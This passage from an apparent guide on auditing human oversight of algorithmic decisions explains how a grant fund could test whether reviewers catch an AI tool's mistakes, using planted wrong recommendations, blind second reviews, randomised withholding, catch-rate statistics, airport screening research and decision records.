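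A written reason is better evidence of meaningful review if it contains a detail the reviewer could have found only in the file. "Weak research plan" would fit hundreds of applications, whereas "needs 300 patients, but the clinic treats 40 a year" probably fits one. To test how specific the reasons are, an auditor could remove the names from 20 of them, shuffle them and ask a colleague to match them to the applications. However, a reviewer who has already decided to agree with the tool can search the file for a supporting fact, and one who has read nothing can have a language model write a specific reason.

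Successful appeals show that some decisions were wrong, but not how many. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 50 applicants appeal and 25 win. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%, because nobody re-examined the other 950. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out, people may not appeal because they don't know how to or fear that it will count against them. Some who do appeal win because they send a new document, which doesn't mean the reviewer made a mistake. Appeals also don't reveal mistaken approvals, because applicants don't contest them.

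### Planting applications with known mistakes

A more direct test is to give reviewers some recommendations that the organisation knows to be wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this in its draft under the name "mystery shopping". *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out a procedure that also suits human reviewers. Adapted to the fund, it might run as follows:

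1. A panel decides some past applications without seeing any recommendation.
2. The fund keeps an unaltered copy of each file and disguises the applicant.
3. It attaches a wrong recommendation to some files and a sound one to others, and changes nothing else.
4. It puts these files in the reviewers' ordinary queue.
5. It records what each reviewer opened, how long they took and what they decided.
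6. It tells them the results, and removes the test files before awarding any money.

The protocol also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to check for errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes in the ordinary queue, but 18 of 20 similar ones when asked to look for them. This reviewer has the knowledge but isn't using it, so more time per file would probably help more than more training.

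The result of 12 out of 20 gives an estimated catch rate of 60%, with an approximate 95% interval of

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.6 ± 0.21

or 39% to 81%. A firmer estimate needs many more cases.

| Planted mistakes | Margin of error | 95% interval if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 39–81% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 46–74% |
| 93 | ±10 points | 50–70% |
| 369 | ±5 points | 55–65% |

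Twenty cases are enough to answer the simpler question of whether the review is in name only. Someone who overrode one recommendation in five at random would catch 12 or more of the 20 mistakes about once in 10,000 tests. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of mistakes would miss five in a row only 1% of the time. An auditor can therefore use a handful of files to identify a reviewer who isn't looking, but needs many more to tell a good reviewer from a fairly good one.

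The files with sound recommendations matter just as much. The fund's tool is wrong 20% of the time, so a reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes doesn't improve overall accuracy if they also overturn 15% of its sound recommendations.

Reading 93 test files would take about 46 of the fund's 100 hours, a difficulty a large benefits agency would not have. The fund could share a set of test files with other funders, or it could combine the results of several reviewers over several years, though the combined results would describe the team and not any one reviewer.

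### What airports have learned from planted images

Airports have used planted tests for years. Their software projects images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

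About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. But the screeners' scores rose over the four years until most were high, and it then took 189 images to reach the same reliability. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. An organisation that plants applications should therefore keep replacing them, starting with the ones everybody catches.

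The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the planted images were more likely to pass these tests, so the planted images measured something useful. However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. A fund's catch rate may similarly overstate how well reviewers catch the tool's real mistakes if the planted ones are more obvious. The airport data lacked a usable count of false alarms, which the fund can get by recording how often reviewers flag sound recommendations.

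### When experts disagree about the right answer

Experts often disagree about applications, whereas a bag either contains a prohibited item or doesn't. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a medical study, gives an idea of how large such disagreement can be. Ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors in an AI system's clinical decisions. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The annotators agreed most about whether the AI had made a mistake at all (0.28), less about whether it could do at least moderate harm (0.16), and hardly more than chance about whether it was unacceptable (0.04). Kappa can be low even when people often agree, if they put nearly every case in the same category. Even so, the results of a test based on one annotator's answers would have depended heavily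 on which annotator was chosen.

The fund could have five experts judge each file separately and plant only those on which at least four agree. This makes the answers defensible, but it also makes the test easier because it drops the borderline applications, where reviewers most need judgement. If the panel splits on 30% of files, the catch rate applies only to the other 70%. The fund shouldn't count either decision on a split file as an error, but it can still check whether the reviewer considered the facts that divided the panel.

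The experts must not see the tool's recommendation, or it may influence the answers that the fund later uses to judge the reviewers. They should also see only the evidence that was available at the time, as the annotators did in the medical study, because a project that later failed may have been reasonable to support.

### Blind second review

The fund can also test reviewers on live applications by having a second person decide some of them without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The EDPS describes this kind of parallel review as a way to stop one person's judgement from influencing another's.

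Two careful readers often differ, so just counting disagreements between the original reviewer and the second reader would be misleading. A third person, who also reads blind, provides a baseline. Suppose the second readers disagree with the tool on 30 of 100 files, and the third readers agree with the second readers on 20 of those 30. If the original reviewers, who saw the tool's recommendation, agreed with the second readers on only 8 of the 30, the recommendation probably changed about 12 decisions. A panel would then have to judge whether those changes improved the decisions, since the tool may sometimes have been right.

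Blind review can also be routine. DWP caseworkers don't see the risk scores, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. DWP therefore can't learn from their decisions how staff would respond to seeing a recommendation, but it also has less need to know.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

Another test is to have a computer randomly choose which files show a recommendation. The tool still scores every file, and the system stores the hidden recommendations for later comparison.

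*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed the first randomised experiment on algorithm-assisted decisions about people awaiting trial. A judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some cases. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge may have ignored it, or may usually have reached the same conclusion without it.

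Whether the recommendations make decisions better is harder to establish, because nobody learns how refused applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that randomisation helps to overcome it. For example, a lender shows its staff the recommendation for 2,000 loan applicants and hides it for another 2,000. Because chance formed the groups, each should contain roughly the same number of people who would repay, *G*. The lender doesn't know *G*, but the number of good applicants it refused in each group is *G* minus the number who received a loan and repaid it. If 720 repaid in the group with recommendations and 640 in the group without, the difference in wrongly refused applicants is

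(*G* − 720) − (*G* − 640) = −80

so showing the recommendations saved about 80 good applicants from refusal, give or take 59. The lender can count the bad loans in each group directly.

This comparison shows whether the tool helps the reviewer. To find out whether the reviewer improves on the tool, the lender has to compare the reviewer's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. This is harder because the tool would have approved some people whom staff refused. In the judge's case, following the score alone would have led to more misclassifications, for both missed court dates and new violent offences, than the judge made with or without the score.

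### Why a short trial can mislead

Reviewers may behave differently once they are used to a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson (2018), in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A trial limited to the first few weeks would have overestimated the tool's lasting influence.

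In the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28. Someone who handles 20 files a day would make that many decisions by the second day. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases.

A longer trial doesn't solve the problem if it hides recommendations file by file, because each reviewer then gets less exposure to the tool than in normal use. Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which people might change. They may agree with the tool more as they get used to it, agree less after seeing it fail, or gradually learn when to trust it. File-by-file trials give a biased estimate in all three. For growing automation bias, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

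−(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b*

where *p* is the share of files that show a recommendation, *a* is the tool's accuracy and *b* is how much constant exposure raises agreement. The fund's tool is right 80% of the time. Suppose constant use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, and a trial hides half the recommendations. Agreement then rises by only 10 points in the trial, which underestimates the gain in accuracy by 6 points. The gain is real in this simple model because agreeing more often with a tool that is usually right raises accuracy on average. But the trial would also overestimate by 10 points the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and wrongly refused applicants depend on that share.

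Wang and Baiocchi's solution is the trial with staggered starts and stops described earlier, but it needs many decision-makers. In their simulations of automation bias, it needed at least 175 to give more accurate estimates than the file-by-file design when the effect of exposure was strong (*b* = 0.2), and about 833 when the effect was half as strong.

Smaller organisations could repeat the test with planted mistakes after a month, six months and a year. If each test had only 20 planted mistakes, a fall from 12 catches to 8 could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 60% of mistakes caught to 40%, they would need nearly 100 planted mistakes in each test.

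### Who has published such tests

Most of the published trials come from researchers working with public bodies. Besides the judge's case, they include the child-protection trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron and colleagues. The Home Office published its pilot of asylum summaries, but the pilot did not test whether staff caught bad summaries. No employer, lender or funder seems to have published what share of planted mistakes its reviewers caught.

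This gap is serious because organisations cite their reviewers when they defend their tools. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) calls human intervention "the ultimate safeguard". A catch rate would be good evidence for such a claim, and Green wants such evidence before an agency adopts a tool. EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) that institutions publish the results of empirical tests of their human oversight.

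### The ethics of planting and withholding

If the fund plants 40 applications a year, its reviewers spend 20 hours on them that they could have spent on 40 real ones. A planted application could also push a real applicant down the list if the fund forgot to remove it. Airports avoid a similar problem by telling the screener at once that an image was planted, and the screener then checks the bag again without it.

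Planting files also involves some deception. It seems fair to tell staff that tests happen but not when, and the airport's screeners knew about their tests. Past applicants did not send their personal details for this purpose, so the organisation should disguise those details thoroughly or invent the files.

Withholding a recommendation can do more harm. The comparison group in Grimon and Mills's trial, for example, went without a tool that turned out to protect children from injury, though nobody knew beforehand whether it would make decisions better or worse. A trial is easiest to justify while the benefit is uncertain, provided that every applicant still gets a full reading and someone independent can stop the trial. Once there is good evidence that a tool protects people, planted past cases are a better way to test its reviewers. Adding a group in which the tool decides alone would be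 informative, but it would subject those applicants to solely automated decisions.

### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

An auditor who examines a decision a year later needs records that the organisation made at the time, because the tool may have changed and the reviewer will have forgotten the case.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The recommendation exactly as shown, with the time and the tool's version | What advice the reviewer saw |
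| The documents opened, and when | Whether the reviewer looked at the decisive evidence, and whether this was before or after seeing the advice |
| The provisional judgement, if the process asks for one | Whether the advice changed the reviewer's mind |
| The final outcome and who approved it | Whether a manager reversed the reviewer |
| The reasons, for agreements as well as overrides | Whether the reviewer considered this applicant's circumstances |

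The ICO's audit toolkit asks organisations to log what reviewers considered when making final decisions, as well as their reasons for overriding the AI. If organisations logged reasons only for overrides, they would have no record of why reviewers let mistakes through.

Records of what a reviewer opened and when can show a court what went wrong. For the applicant who typed £400,000 instead of £40,000, they might show that the recommendation to refuse appeared at 10:02, the reviewer never opened the itemised costs, and the refusal went out at 10:03. The records are weaker evidence that a review was done properly, since a reviewer can open a document without reading it. But an organisation that recorded only the reviewer's final click would find it hard to meet the standard that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set for Uber. Applications below the cut-off leave no such records, so an auditor has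 to sample them separately.

### Whether monitoring makes reviewers worse

Reviewers who know that their employer records every click may take fewer risks, though Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says this depends partly on how the organisation monitors them and explains the monitoring. Polish job counsellors had reason to worry, because their handbook said that the system recorded any change. If an organisation examines as many agreements as overrides, its reviewers have less reason to think that agreeing is safer.

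Managers should not set a minimum override rate to prove that their reviewers are independent, because it can force reviewers to overturn sound recommendations. If a tool is wrong in 4 of 200 cases and reviewers must override 10%, at least 16 of their 20 overrides will be wrong. A target for the catch rate alone would also encourage needless overrides, so managers should judge the catch rate together with the share of sound recommendations that reviewers overturned.

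Punishing someone for a poor score on a few planted files would also be unfair. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. At the airport, reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images per screener in each half-year, and the average screener saw 345. A fund with 20 planted mistakes per reviewer has far fewer. It can still use the results to decide who needs help and whether the whole team has too little time, and it can follow the EDPS's advice to look for the causes of a missed error in the system before blaming the person.

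Reviewers may read more carefully when they suspect a test, so a single announced test will probably overstate their normal performance. Planting a few test files throughout the year reduces this problem, because reviewers who can't tell which files are tests have a reason to read all of them carefully.
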